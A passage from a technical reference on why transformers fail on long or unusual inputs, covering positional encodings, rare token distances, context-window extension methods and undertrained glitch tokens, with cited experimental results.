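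On both tasks, the transformer's accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while an LSTM's stayed perfect. The researchers then shifted the positions of each training sequence by a random amount, so that training covered every position in the test. This improved accuracy on longer sequences but didn't make it perfect. Removing the positional encoding had a similar effect.

For parity, Liu and colleagues suggest that the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether that count is odd. A longer sequence can contain more 1s than any training sequence did, and the network has never learned the answer for that count. If this is right, unusual counts should also cause errors at the training length, and they found that they do. Networks trained on 100 bits, with 0s and 1s equally likely, lost accuracy as the share of 1s moved away from half. Fewer than one such training sequence in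 a billion has 80 or more 1s, and training used at most a million sequences. The training data lacks examples of certain counts, which no positional encoding can supply. Transformers that wrote out the running state and favoured recent symbols handled both longer sequences and unusual shares of 1s perfectly.

Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, avoided unseen positions by making every input 256 tokens long. The network had to copy ten random numbers after a delay, and only the length of the delay changed. In training, the marker after the original numbers and the marker where copying began were 15 to 25 tokens apart.

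All the types of network did well at the delays used in training. At other delays, networks with rotary encoding did worst, those with ALiBi did better, and those with no position encoding did best. The rotary networks had already processed every position and rotation angle during training, but they had never had to retrieve anything across those other delays. Training on more varied delays widened the range at which the networks did well, though the range grew less than the variety did. The curves show the best of five runs, but the runs differed little. Network size made more difference, and small networks without an encoding had trouble learning the task even at the training delays.

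Rotary encoding did well in Singh and colleagues' task and badly in this one, but the results are compatible. Their task requires copying from two places back, a distance that is the same at every length and that rotary encoding preserves. In this task, a longer delay changes the correct distance, so a preference for particular distances leads to the wrong token.

### Randomizing positions or leaving them out

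One remedy is to give the tokens in each training text random position numbers, in increasing order, from a range much larger than the text's length. Four tokens might get 3, 17, 18 and 42. Rows for high positions then get trained even though all the texts are short. The network also has to learn to use the order of the numbers, because the gaps between them keep changing.

Opper and colleagues included this method in their comparison of four-layer transformers. Besides the flip-flop task, they tested copying a string made up of ten possible symbols, and finding the symbol that had followed a given symbol earlier in the input. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols. The table shows the percentage of longer sequences the networks got entirely right, averaged over four seeds.

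| Encoding | Find the next symbol, 50–100 | Copy, 50–100 | Copy, 100–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 12.4 | 0 |
| Learned table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned bias for each distance | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Rotary | 7.9 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Random positions | 45.4 | 27.0 | 0 |
| Forget gate | 15.0 | 97.7 | 66.0 |
| Threshold first, then distance (TRA) | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

Random positions clearly help compared with an ordinary learned table, but results varied greatly between seeds around the average of 45.4. The scoring is also strict. Assuming independent errors, a network that copies each symbol with 95 percent accuracy would get a string of 150 symbols entirely right less than once in a thousand tries, so the zeros don't mean that the networks were guessing. The designs in the last two rows did better, and both change how attention discards or discounts other tokens.

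Random whole numbers still have a highest value, and a long enough text will exceed it. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, avoid this by drawing fractions between 0 and 1, sorting them and multiplying them by 1,000. In use, a text of $N$ tokens longer than those in training gets the evenly spaced positions

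$$p_i = 1000 \cdot \frac{2i-1}{2N}.$$

A longer text packs its tokens more closely into the same range. A network using this method with a sinusoidal encoding copied inputs twice the training length with about 80 percent accuracy. A network without any encoding dropped to about 20 percent at one and a half times the training length. With rotary encoding, random whole numbers did worse than fractions, apparently because they needed more training.

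The spacing of positions matters as well as their range. When Shimizu and colleagues drew the training positions from a bell curve instead of uniformly but kept even spacing in the test, rotary accuracy on longer inputs fell from 83.7 percent to zero. It recovered to 81.9 percent when the test positions followed the same bell curve. Rotary scores depend only on distances, so accuracy probably fell because the bell curve had crowded tokens in the middle and spread them out at the ends, while the test spaced them evenly.

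The benefit for ordinary language is less certain. Models of about 100 million parameters, trained on web text, were tested on seven sets of commonsense questions. On questions longer than the training window, average accuracy rose from 34.5 to 35.8 percent. This test could hardly have revealed a large effect, because several scores were close to chance with either method. On HellaSwag, which has four options per question, accuracy was about 25 percent.

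Leaving out the positional encoding removes the problem of untrained rows, but the network must infer position without it. Opper and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, in which each token attends to the first token as an anchor, and the anchor's signal weakens as more tokens share the attention. If attention is even, the anchor has a weight of $1/n$ at position $n$. This weight changes by 0.033 between positions 5 and 6 but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101, so neighbouring positions are harder to tell apart on long inputs. This fits the table, in which networks without an encoding do somewhat better than rotary ones just beyond the training length and fail further out.

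### Overfitting to the training length

More recent work suggests that the training procedure can cause failures that people usually blame on the encoding. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 400 million parameters on texts of 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones throughout training. Performance on texts two to four times as long improved, then got worse. With weight decay, it peaked between 12,000 and 28,000 steps. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55 percent higher, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its peak. The researchers regard the decline as overfitting to a particular length.

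They found that *dropout*, the random zeroing of vector entries that also reduced errors in the flip-flop task, counteracts this if applied at the right point in the network. Transformers usually apply dropout before a normalization step that rescales each vector. Dropout changes how much that step rescales the vector, so the next layer receives systematically different inputs in training and in use. Applying dropout after the normalization keeps the average input the same in both. The mismatch from the usual order may also explain why dropout harmed Zhou and colleagues' addition models on longer numbers.

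The strongest test used SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, at a stage when it had trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Some of its layers use rotary encoding and the others use none. The researchers restricted the rotary layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens, so these layers never had to handle an unseen distance. The model still scored 0 percent at finding a planted sentence in a text of 8,000 tokens. The researchers then trained it on another billion tokens, still in texts of 4,000 tokens. Its score stayed at 0 percent without dropout, but with 30 percent dropout after the normalization it scored 100 percent at every length up to 256,000 tokens.

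An untrained position or distance can't explain the original result of zero, because the restricted model had neither. That model also didn't need longer training texts. Dropout didn't completely solve harder tasks, however. On RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks, it lowered accuracy at the training length from 83.5 to 74.1 percent, while raising it from about 1 to 50.6 percent at 8,000 tokens and from 0 to 25.5 percent at 32,000 tokens.

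Dropout also helped Mamba 2, a recurrent-style model, which supports the view that the problem isn't specific to positional encodings or even to transformers. In SmolLM3, increasing the attention scores with length to counteract dilution raised accuracy further on a task with many worked examples. This gain was about 8 points at 128,000 tokens and beyond with a refined form of dropout. Overfitting to a length and attention dilution therefore seem to be at least partly separate causes of the problem.

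### Rows that training used only seldom

The evidence that rows with only a little training cause errors is much weaker than the evidence on untrained rows.

The best candidate for a model with undertrained positions is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Its text encoder has a learned table of 77 rows, one for each position, but most captions in its training data were short. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the first 20 rows as well trained and the other 57 as insufficiently trained. They inferred this from a retrieval test in which accuracy hardly improved once captions exceeded 20 tokens, and didn't count how often training used each row. To make room for longer captions, they kept the first 20 rows unchanged, stretched the rest by interpolation, and trained the model further. Stretching all the rows equally had damaged performance on short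 captions, which is consistent with the first rows containing more precise information.

In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested later positions by putting one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions, which together averaged about 47 tokens. The copies add almost no information but move the description to later positions. Retrieval performance fell in all four models tested, and it fell steeply in Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 after only one or two copies. Anyone can easily trigger this weakness on purpose by adding such sentences.

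However, the filler also makes the text longer and stranger, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rows. Swapping the two sentences adds no tokens, and it also reduced accuracy in all four models, by 8.5 points in SigLIP2. But the first sentence usually summarizes the whole image, and the models may simply have learned to rely on the summary coming first.

Lavoie and colleagues suspected that the rows had been trained unevenly, so during further training they put empty padding tokens in front of some captions to make the words use later rows more often. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points on three benchmarks and fell by 1.1 on a fourth. They had earlier left the summary sentence out of one of the two captions used for each image, which improved accuracy on long captions by 5.7 and 9.9 points. Most of the weakness they could repair therefore seems to have come from reliance on the summary,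 and at most a small part from the rows.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on ordinary sentences whose tokens were numbered from, say, 101 instead of 1, which left relative distances within each sentence unchanged. GPT-2, OPT and BART became much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, while RoBERTa was largely unaffected. GPT-2 gave more than 70 percent of the sentences their highest probability when they started at the usual position. OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters also did worse on most of the tasks, and the larger ones were more sensitive to the shift.

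These rows had enough training, though. Developers usually train such models on windows filled with several sentences, so the later rows appear about as often as the early ones. But training rarely or never included a sentence at position 101 with almost nothing before it. Sinha and colleagues therefore show that a rare combination of familiar rows can cause errors. This finding fits the results on sorting and parity better than it fits the idea of a poorly trained row.

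In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia (2023) plotted the rows of GPT-2's table in the three dimensions that explain most of their variation. The rows form a spiral, except for the last one, for position 1,023, which lies away from it. Yedidia couldn't explain why, but the row may have received no useful gradient. No later tokens can attend to the last position, so its row can affect only the prediction of the token after it. If training scored only predictions of tokens inside the 1,024-token window, that prediction never counted towards the loss. The row would then be untrained, as in Singh and colleagues' table, despite appearing in every full window. Yedidia examined only the geometry and didn't test whether GPT-2 makes more errors at that position.

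None of these studies convincingly tested seldom-trained rows. A convincing test would control how often training uses each row, keep everything else the same, and then compare the same text at different positions.

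## Rarely trained distances in long-context language models

Even when training covers every position, long distances between tokens are rarer than short ones. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, distance $i$ occurs $2048-i$ times, so there are 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance of 2,047. Distances of 1,024 or more cover half the range but make up only 25 percent of all pairs, and those of 1,536 or more make up about 6 percent.

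Real documents are often shorter than this, which lowers the shares further. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, counted distances in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens. In a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of texts with lengths $|s|$, distance $i$ occurs

$$f(i) = \sum_{s \in \mathcal{C}} \max(|s| - i,\ 0)$$

times. With long documents split into pieces of 2,048 tokens, the two shares fell below 20 and 5 percent. That is only a little lower than in full sequences, so at this size most of the imbalance comes from arithmetic. If all lengths up to 2,048 were equally common, the shares would be 12.5 and 1.6 percent.

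Most open language models use rotary encoding, which has no separate parameters for each distance. The same weights compute attention scores at distances 10 and 1,500, so none are left untrained, as the spare rows of a learned position table are. Errors at long distances could still occur because training includes too few examples to constrain the scores there, or because the geometry of rotary encoding works badly at those distances however many examples there are.

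### Usable context and exposure

A model's *context window* is the longest input it accepts. Its *effective context length*, the longest input on which it still meets a fixed standard, is often much shorter. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B has a window of 128,000 tokens (128K), but its effective length on the RULER benchmark was only 64K. Most open models of the time had an effective length of less than half their training length.

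To find out why, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a context window of 2,048 tokens and one with 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and asked each model to find them. They lengthened the text in steps of 128 tokens until the model could no longer find at least two of the four.

The model with a 4,096-token window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion training tokens, while the model with a 2,048-token window needed about a trillion. A full 4,096-token window has about 0.66 pairs of tokens 1,400 apart for every token it contains, compared with 0.32 in a full 2,048-token window, so such pairs occur about twice as often in training with the longer window. When An and colleagues plotted effective length against how often that distance had occurred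 in training, the two models' curves lined up. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 after about 100 billion occurrences of that distance, although 1,280 is 63 percent of the shorter window and 31 percent of the longer one.

The rotation speeds stay fixed throughout training, so geometry alone can't account for this growth. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of how often each distance appears in training. More tokens and longer windows also give a model more training in picking one token out of many, and more cases in which distant text helps to predict the next word. Most pairs of tokens 1,280 apart don't help with that prediction, so the number of useful examples must be far below 100 billion.

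*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* argues that positions in the last quarter of the context window barely affect the training loss because they are rare in training. But when a window is full, a quarter of its tokens are there, so the argument fits best when the window is much longer than most of the training texts.

Results for other models fit this. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with windows of 4K and 8K, scored 98.0 and 99.8 percent on the four-number test at their full training lengths. The longest distances are a small share of the pairs in these windows too, but both models had trained on more text than the two experimental models. Llama-3.1-8B, which continued training on longer texts to reach a 128K window, scored only 66.0 percent at that length. The absolute number of examples may matter more than their share, as with the planted documents that taught models to respond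 to a trigger phrase.

### Giving distant tokens nearer positions

An and colleagues then asked whether an already trained model would do better if they replaced its rare distances with common ones. Their method, STRING, changes only the distances that the rotary encoding uses, not the text or the weights. The table shows how it works for the last token of a nine-token text.

| Distance from the last token | | | | | | | | | |
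|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting 3 from distances of 3 or more | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding 1 back to the shifted distances | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the rare distances 6, 7 and 8. It also puts the token three places back at distance 0, where the model would confuse it with the last token. Adding a small number back to the shifted distances keeps the nearest tokens nearest. In this example, that brings back a distance of 6, but in a real window the addition has little effect. For a 128K window, the method subtracts about 43,700 and adds back 128, so no shifted distance exceeds about 87,500. This is below the distance of about 90,000 beyond which Llama 3.1 8B had begun to fail.

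The gains were large for some models. On the four-number test, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 66.0 to 95.2 percent, and the average over seven models rose from 67.8 to 85.7 percent. On RULER at 128K, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 66.6 to 81.7 and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B from 53.7 to 84.6, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3 points on RULER at that length.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. On InfiniteBench, another set of long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's average rose by 11.6 points, but about 70 percent of that gain came from one task, finding the value paired with a given key in a long list. Its score on that task rose from 2.2 to 76.1 percent, while the average gain on the other eight tasks was about 4 points.

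These results show that the models could already retrieve distant information, but the position numbers had interfered. The number of tokens competing for attention stayed the same, so attention dilution alone can't explain the original failures. In the terms used for the smaller networks, the models were misapplying a working lookup.

But the gains don't prove that rarity was the cause. STRING replaces rare distances with ones that were more common in training, but these are also shorter, which would help if rotary encoding worked worse at long range. An and colleagues also tested three other methods that rearrange positions, setting each to treat two thirds of the window as the training length, so they should have avoided the rare distances too. The three methods' average scores on the four-number test were 67.3, 69.6 and 73.1, compared with 67.8 for the unmodified models and 85.7 for STRING.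 Avoiding rare distances was evidently not enough to produce STRING's gains, which makes the rarity explanation less certain. However, one of them, Self-Extend, gives groups of neighbouring distant tokens the same position, so a loss of precision may have cancelled the benefit.

Lengthening distances can also help. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a question and 100 passages, one of which contained the answer, for a total of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was 27 percent when that passage came first and 45 percent when it came last. They then added a gap of 10,000 to the position numbers halfway through the passages, which moved the first half further from the question. Accuracy rose to between 50 and 53 percent wherever the answer was.

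If rare distances caused the errors, this change should have caused more of them. Instead it helped, even when the passage containing the answer came last and its distance from the question stayed the same. This is most likely because pushing half of the irrelevant passages further away reduced their influence. Even after the change, the longest distances were only about a fifth of the model's window, so the experiment didn't test the rarest ones. The gap also made little difference to Qwen-2.5-14B. Still, the experiment shows that renumbering tokens can help for reasons other than making distances more familiar.

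### Fast and slow rotations

A setting called the *base* determines how widely the speeds of the rotating pairs differ. With 64 pairs and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3, pair $n$ turns by

$$\omega_n = 500{,}000^{-n/64}$$

radians per token, with $n$ running from 0 to 63. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, calculate that over 32,768 tokens the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns and the slowest about 0.01 of a turn, or less than 5 degrees.

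The attention score at distance $m$ is a sum of waves with these speeds,

$$S(m) = \sum_n A_n \cos(m\,\omega_n + \varphi_n),$$

where the strengths $A_n$ and starting angles $\varphi_n$ depend on the content of the two tokens. Fast waves change noticeably from one token to the next, so they can distinguish neighbouring positions. Over long distances, though, their sum behaves like random noise. Slow waves keep the score steady, which lets attention prefer relevant content, but they hardly distinguish a token from its neighbour.

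Wu, Du and Peng define a failure for each side of this trade-off. *Semantic reversal* means that a change of distance alone reverses which of two tokens attention prefers. For the query "country", the key "France" should score higher than "chair". Let $D(m)$ be the difference between their scores when both are at distance $m$. If $D(0)$ is positive, a reversal occurs at every distance where $D(m)$ is negative. *Positional insensitivity* means that moving a token by one place hardly changes its score:

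$$\frac{|S(m+1)-S(m)|}{\sqrt{\sum_n A_n^2}} < \zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a chosen threshold.

A simplified case with two waves shows why length matters. Suppose that

$$D(m) = \cos(m) + 2\cos(\omega m),$$

where $\omega$ is the slowest of the 64 speeds. At first the second term stays close to 2, so the difference remains positive, while the fast wave still distinguishes neighbours. After about 427,000 tokens, the slow wave has turned by 60 degrees and its term falls below 1. The difference then becomes negative at some distances. Over many full turns of the slow wave, it is negative about half the time.

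*RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. As the context grows, the chance that rotary attention reverses its ranking of two tokens approaches one half, as does the chance that it scores a much more distant position above a nearer one. A higher base slows the rotations, which makes attention better at distinguishing tokens but worse at distinguishing positions.

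### A limit on context length

The later paper by Wu, Du and Peng allows the waves to have unequal strengths, as they do in trained models. For a given comparison between two tokens, it sets a tolerated share of reversals $\delta$ and a required sensitivity $\zeta$. Under certain conditions, there is then a length $M_{\max}$ such that

$$M > M_{\max} \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\text{rev}}(M) > \delta \quad\text{or}\quad \max_m g(m) < \zeta.$$

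Here $p_{\text{rev}}(M)$ is the share of distances up to $M$ that have a reversal, and $g(m)$ is the fraction in the definition of positional insensitivity, computed for the difference $D$.

In the argument, a pair counts as fast if it turns often enough within a window of length $M$. The remaining pairs turn so little per token that their contribution to sensitivity is at most proportional to $1/M$. In longer windows, the fast pairs must therefore supply more of the required sensitivity. Their waves average close to zero over all distances, with random-looking fluctuations, so the lower bound on reversals rises as their share of the sensitivity grows.

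$M_{\max}$ depends on the rotation speeds, the two tolerances and how closely the scores follow a bell curve, so it isn't a fixed number of tokens at which rotary models stop working. It applies only to lengths where the bell-curve approximation holds, and windows shorter than $M_{\max}$ aren't guaranteed to work. The result covers a single comparison in one attention head, while a network can divide the work among many heads. However, Du and colleagues report that using several heads and layers did not overcome the limitations in their experiments.

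Wu, Du and Peng measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to semantic reversal, while tasks that involved finding the right item among several similar ones were relatively more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The main exception was finding the item next to a given one, which was among the settings most prone to reversal in Qwen but not in Llama.

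The researchers then strengthened or weakened the fast pairs in selected heads, or stopped them from rotating, without retraining the models. Accuracy improved on 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and on 32 for Llama, by up to 25. Because the input length and position numbers stayed the same, these gains are more direct evidence than STRING's that the rotations matter. They may be overstated, though, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the best result on the same examples.

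### How training data selects the speeds

Rotary encoding provides a range of rotation speeds, but training determines which ones a model relies on. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B used its speeds almost equally before training and mostly the slow ones afterwards. This pattern hardly changed between prompts.

They explain it by how far back useful information extends in the training data. A wave of speed $\theta$ can order distances unambiguously only up to half a turn, or $\pi/\theta$ tokens. If useful information lies within $W$ tokens, the speed must be no higher than $\pi/W$. Among the speeds that satisfy this, a higher one separates positions better, so the best choice is

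$$\theta^\star = \frac{\pi}{W}.$$

To test the formula, they trained small networks on sequences of 4,096 numbers arranged in blocks. Each number in a block was the same hidden value plus random noise, and the network had to reproduce the number 16 places back. Only the block length $B$ changed, from 32 to 2,048. The average speed the networks used followed $3.02/B$, close to the predicted $\pi/B$.

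All sequences in these experiments had the same length, so each distance occurred equally often in every experiment. The experiments differed only in the range over which distant numbers carried information about the answer, and this difference changed how the network used its rotations. Two corpora with the same number of token pairs at each distance can therefore teach a model to handle distance differently.

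Training length has a similar effect. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found that query vectors in several language models are unusually large in a narrow band of pairs. They predict that the band forms around the pair whose wave varies most over the training window. That pair makes about 0.58 of a turn, close to the half turn in the theory of Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie. For Llama 3, they predicted pair 38 of 64 and measured an average of about 43.

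Llama 3 hardly used its slowest pairs on ordinary text. When Oka and colleagues stopped the slowest quarter from rotating, the model's *perplexity* on texts of 4,096 tokens stayed at 2.29. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Stopping the slowest half raised it to 84.5. The result doesn't hold for every architecture, since Phi-3, a Microsoft model, became much worse with only the slowest tenth stopped.

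Oka and colleagues also trained smaller models with the base set equal to the training length, which moved the band to the slowest pairs. This improved performance on texts longer than those in training but worsened it on shorter ones. With a training length of 2,048, for example, perplexity on texts of 1,024 tokens was 21.5, compared with 19.7 for a base of 10,000. A very high base had the opposite effect. The choice of speeds therefore trades performance on longer texts against performance on shorter ones, even though the data influences how the model uses those speeds.

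### Stretching a window after training

Developers usually train a model on fairly short texts first and extend its context window later. In a model that uses rotary position embeddings with a base of 500,000, only 35 of the 64 dimension pairs make a full turn within an 8,192-token window. On longer texts, the other 29 reach angles that never occurred in training.

*Position interpolation* avoids this by dividing every rotation speed by $\alpha$ when extending the window by a factor of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, tokens 20,000 apart get the angles originally used for a distance of 5,000. The angles between neighbouring tokens also shrink to a quarter of their original size, which makes those tokens harder to distinguish.

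Later methods are meant to limit this drawback. YaRN uses a fixed rule that scales fast and slow pairs differently, and Llama 3.1 uses another fixed rule. LongRoPE uses an evolutionary search to find a scaling factor for each pair. Developers typically combine these methods with further training on long texts. Oka and colleagues found that after such extensions, models still relied on nearly the same pairs as before.

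Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie show that stretching should work when the relevant distances in a text grow with its length, and they found that this is roughly true of natural language. Stretching can fail when the relevant distance stays fixed, as in copying the symbol two places back, because the stretched encoding represents that distance as shorter than it is.

Some slowly rotating pairs may remain poorly trained even after an extension. *LLM2IR (2026)* cites measurements of this from the LongRoPE2 project and suggests poor training as a possible reason why document search got worse near the maximum length. Rarity and geometry are hard to separate here because a pair's rotation speed determines which angles occur in training.

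A low base makes even the slow pairs turn fully during training, but making all the angles familiar doesn't solve the problem. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length (2024)* found that models with too low a base could keep a low perplexity on long texts while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. The paper's explanation is that attention loses its preference for tokens similar to the query over random ones as distance grows. It derives a minimum base for each context length.

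### Leading models in late 2026

Retrieval from very long inputs has improved greatly since An and colleagues' study. In the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a demanding current test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks (2026)* listed scores of 76 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 percent on conversations of 512K to a million tokens.

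By September, the problem had nearly disappeared from this test for OpenAI's best model. The announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Conversation length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256K to 512K tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512K to 1M tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

The older model lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, and the newer one lost fewer than 4. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain the improvement, which could come from more long training texts, a different way of encoding positions or something else. The results show that long distances no longer prevent a leading model from finding the right item among similar ones. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

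Models still have trouble with harder tasks on long inputs. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9 percent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7 percent. These scores don't isolate the effect of distance, because combining evidence from many medical documents is difficult in itself. Separating the two effects would require testing the same reasoning on shorter records.

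Models also fail on short inputs, for a much clearer reason. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of 0s and 1s exactly. The strings had between 128 and about 4,000 symbols, far below the models' limits, and distances of this size are common in training. Even so, accuracy often fell well below 50 percent on the longer strings.

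Repetition made the errors more frequent. The researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks remained intact, the less often the models copied the whole string correctly. The proposed explanation is that a model finds its place by looking for a similar stretch of the input and then writes the symbol that followed it, which can fail in a repetitive string because many stretches look alike. The same search works well on ordinary text but is misapplied here, and anyone can trigger the failure by supplying a repetitive string.

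Position could resolve the ambiguity, but the distance from each copied symbol to its source depends on the length of the string. Rotary encoding is better suited to a fixed distance, as in the copying task with changing delays. Wen, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each token a row and a column, with line breaks separating the rows. If the copy starts on a new line, every symbol has the same column offset from its source. One-layer networks trained with this encoding copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length. Fine-tuning an ordinary rotary model, Qwen3-8B, on copying examples did not remove the errors.

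### How far rarity explains the failures

*Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context (2026)* compared two training mixes of equal token count for models that read both text and images. One mix kept the natural range of document lengths, while the other favoured documents close to 128K tokens. The natural mix contained fewer examples of the longest distances, but it led to slightly better results on tests at 128K, by 0.1 to 1.7 points on average depending on the type of task. The scarcity of long distances may therefore not be the main problem. Once a model has some long examples, variety in document length may matter more than extra exposure to the longest ones.

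Geometry can't be the whole explanation either, because models without rotary encoding also fail on long inputs. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models (2025)* found that when Mamba-2 models were trained on sequences that were too short, their perplexity rose sharply beyond the training length. An 85-million-parameter model trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens developed the problem only after about 13 billion training tokens, which resembles the overfitting to length described earlier. These results concern lengths absent from training, so they don't show that rare distances within the window cause errors.

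A model may not need large position numbers for long texts. In *RePo (2025)*, a language model learned to assign its own positions to tokens. These positions were unevenly spaced, and the largest distances between them were much smaller than the text length of 2,000 or 4,000 tokens. Avoiding long distances this way could help whether models handle them poorly because they are rare in training or because of their geometry.

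The open models of 2024 couldn't use the far end of their context windows, probably in good part because long distances were rare in training. Their effective length grew with exposure to those distances, and models with short, well-trained windows had little trouble using the whole window. But how often a distance occurs in training doesn't reliably predict failure. Models fail to copy repetitive strings even at very common distances, and how they use the rotations depends on where the useful information is. Geometry limits how well a single attention score can separate both tokens and positions, and training determines how well the whole network works within that limit.

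## Rare tokens and long runs of one token

The earlier sections covered familiar tokens at unusual positions or distances. A token can also be rare itself, even though it is in the model's vocabulary.

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) simplifies this to a threshold, where a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the sample. A single dataset can push a string over that threshold, so a username that appears thousands of times on one forum can get its own token. If the developers then leave the forum out of the model's training text, the token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears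 in training.

Merging can also produce tokens that serve only as intermediate steps toward longer ones. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 forms "rastructure" before it forms "Infrastructure", and both stay in the vocabulary. In ordinary text the tokenizer usually completes the longer token, so the model rarely receives the shorter one.

### What happens to an unused entry

The model represents each token by a learned vector, its *embedding*, which is one row of a table. The row gets a gradient from the input side only when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, its row keeps its random starting values or shrinks under weight decay, like the rows for untrained positions.

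The output side works differently. There the model scores each possible next token $v$ by multiplying the token's output row $w_v$ with an internal state $h$. If $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to $v$, and the correct next token is a different one, the gradient for the row is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_v} = p_v\,h.$$

Each training example therefore pushes the row of an absent token slightly away from $h$. All absent tokens get similar pushes, so their output rows tend to become alike. In models that use one table for both input and output, the shared rows of unused tokens also drift together.

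Unlike with most cases in this reference, anyone who has a model's weights can look for unused tokens without seeing the training text, which is secret for most models. They can search for embedding rows that are very short or that resemble the rows of tokens known to be unused.

### The first glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident. They were clustering the token embeddings of GPT-2 and related models and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same few strange strings kept coming up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, the 28 tokens nearest to that average were all between 0.062 and 0.064 away from it, which is consistent with training having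 hardly changed their embeddings.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other tokens led an older GPT-3 model to evade the question, insult the user or spell out an unrelated word. These became known as *glitch tokens*. Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested that the text used to build the tokenizer had included web pages, such as Reddit threads, game logs and online shop backends, that the more carefully selected training text left out. Nine days after they published, ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed.

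They also tested all 50,257 tokens by asking for each one to be repeated, and narrowed the failures down to 374. About 133 of these produced bizarre behaviour. The other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". This second group needs a different explanation, because "sovereignty" is a systematic error in which the model completes the word where that piece nearly always occurs, whereas "distribute" has no evident connection with the input.

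### Reading rarity from the weights

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used the traces in the weights to search systematically for undertrained tokens. They measured the length of each token's input row in models with separate input and output tables, and how closely the row resembled those of known unused entries in models with a shared table. They then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious tokens and counted the failures.

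They ran the search on many open models, and comparing two of these shows that the problem comes from a mismatch between the tokenizer and the training text. GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on different text, and it had many more under-trained tokens than GPT-NeoX, whose developers built a new tokenizer for their data.

A newer weight-based check has been tested much less thoroughly. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, analysed only the output table of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and recovered a Chinese glitch token that users had already reported. Recovering one known token doesn't show how many others the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

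### Searching by behaviour

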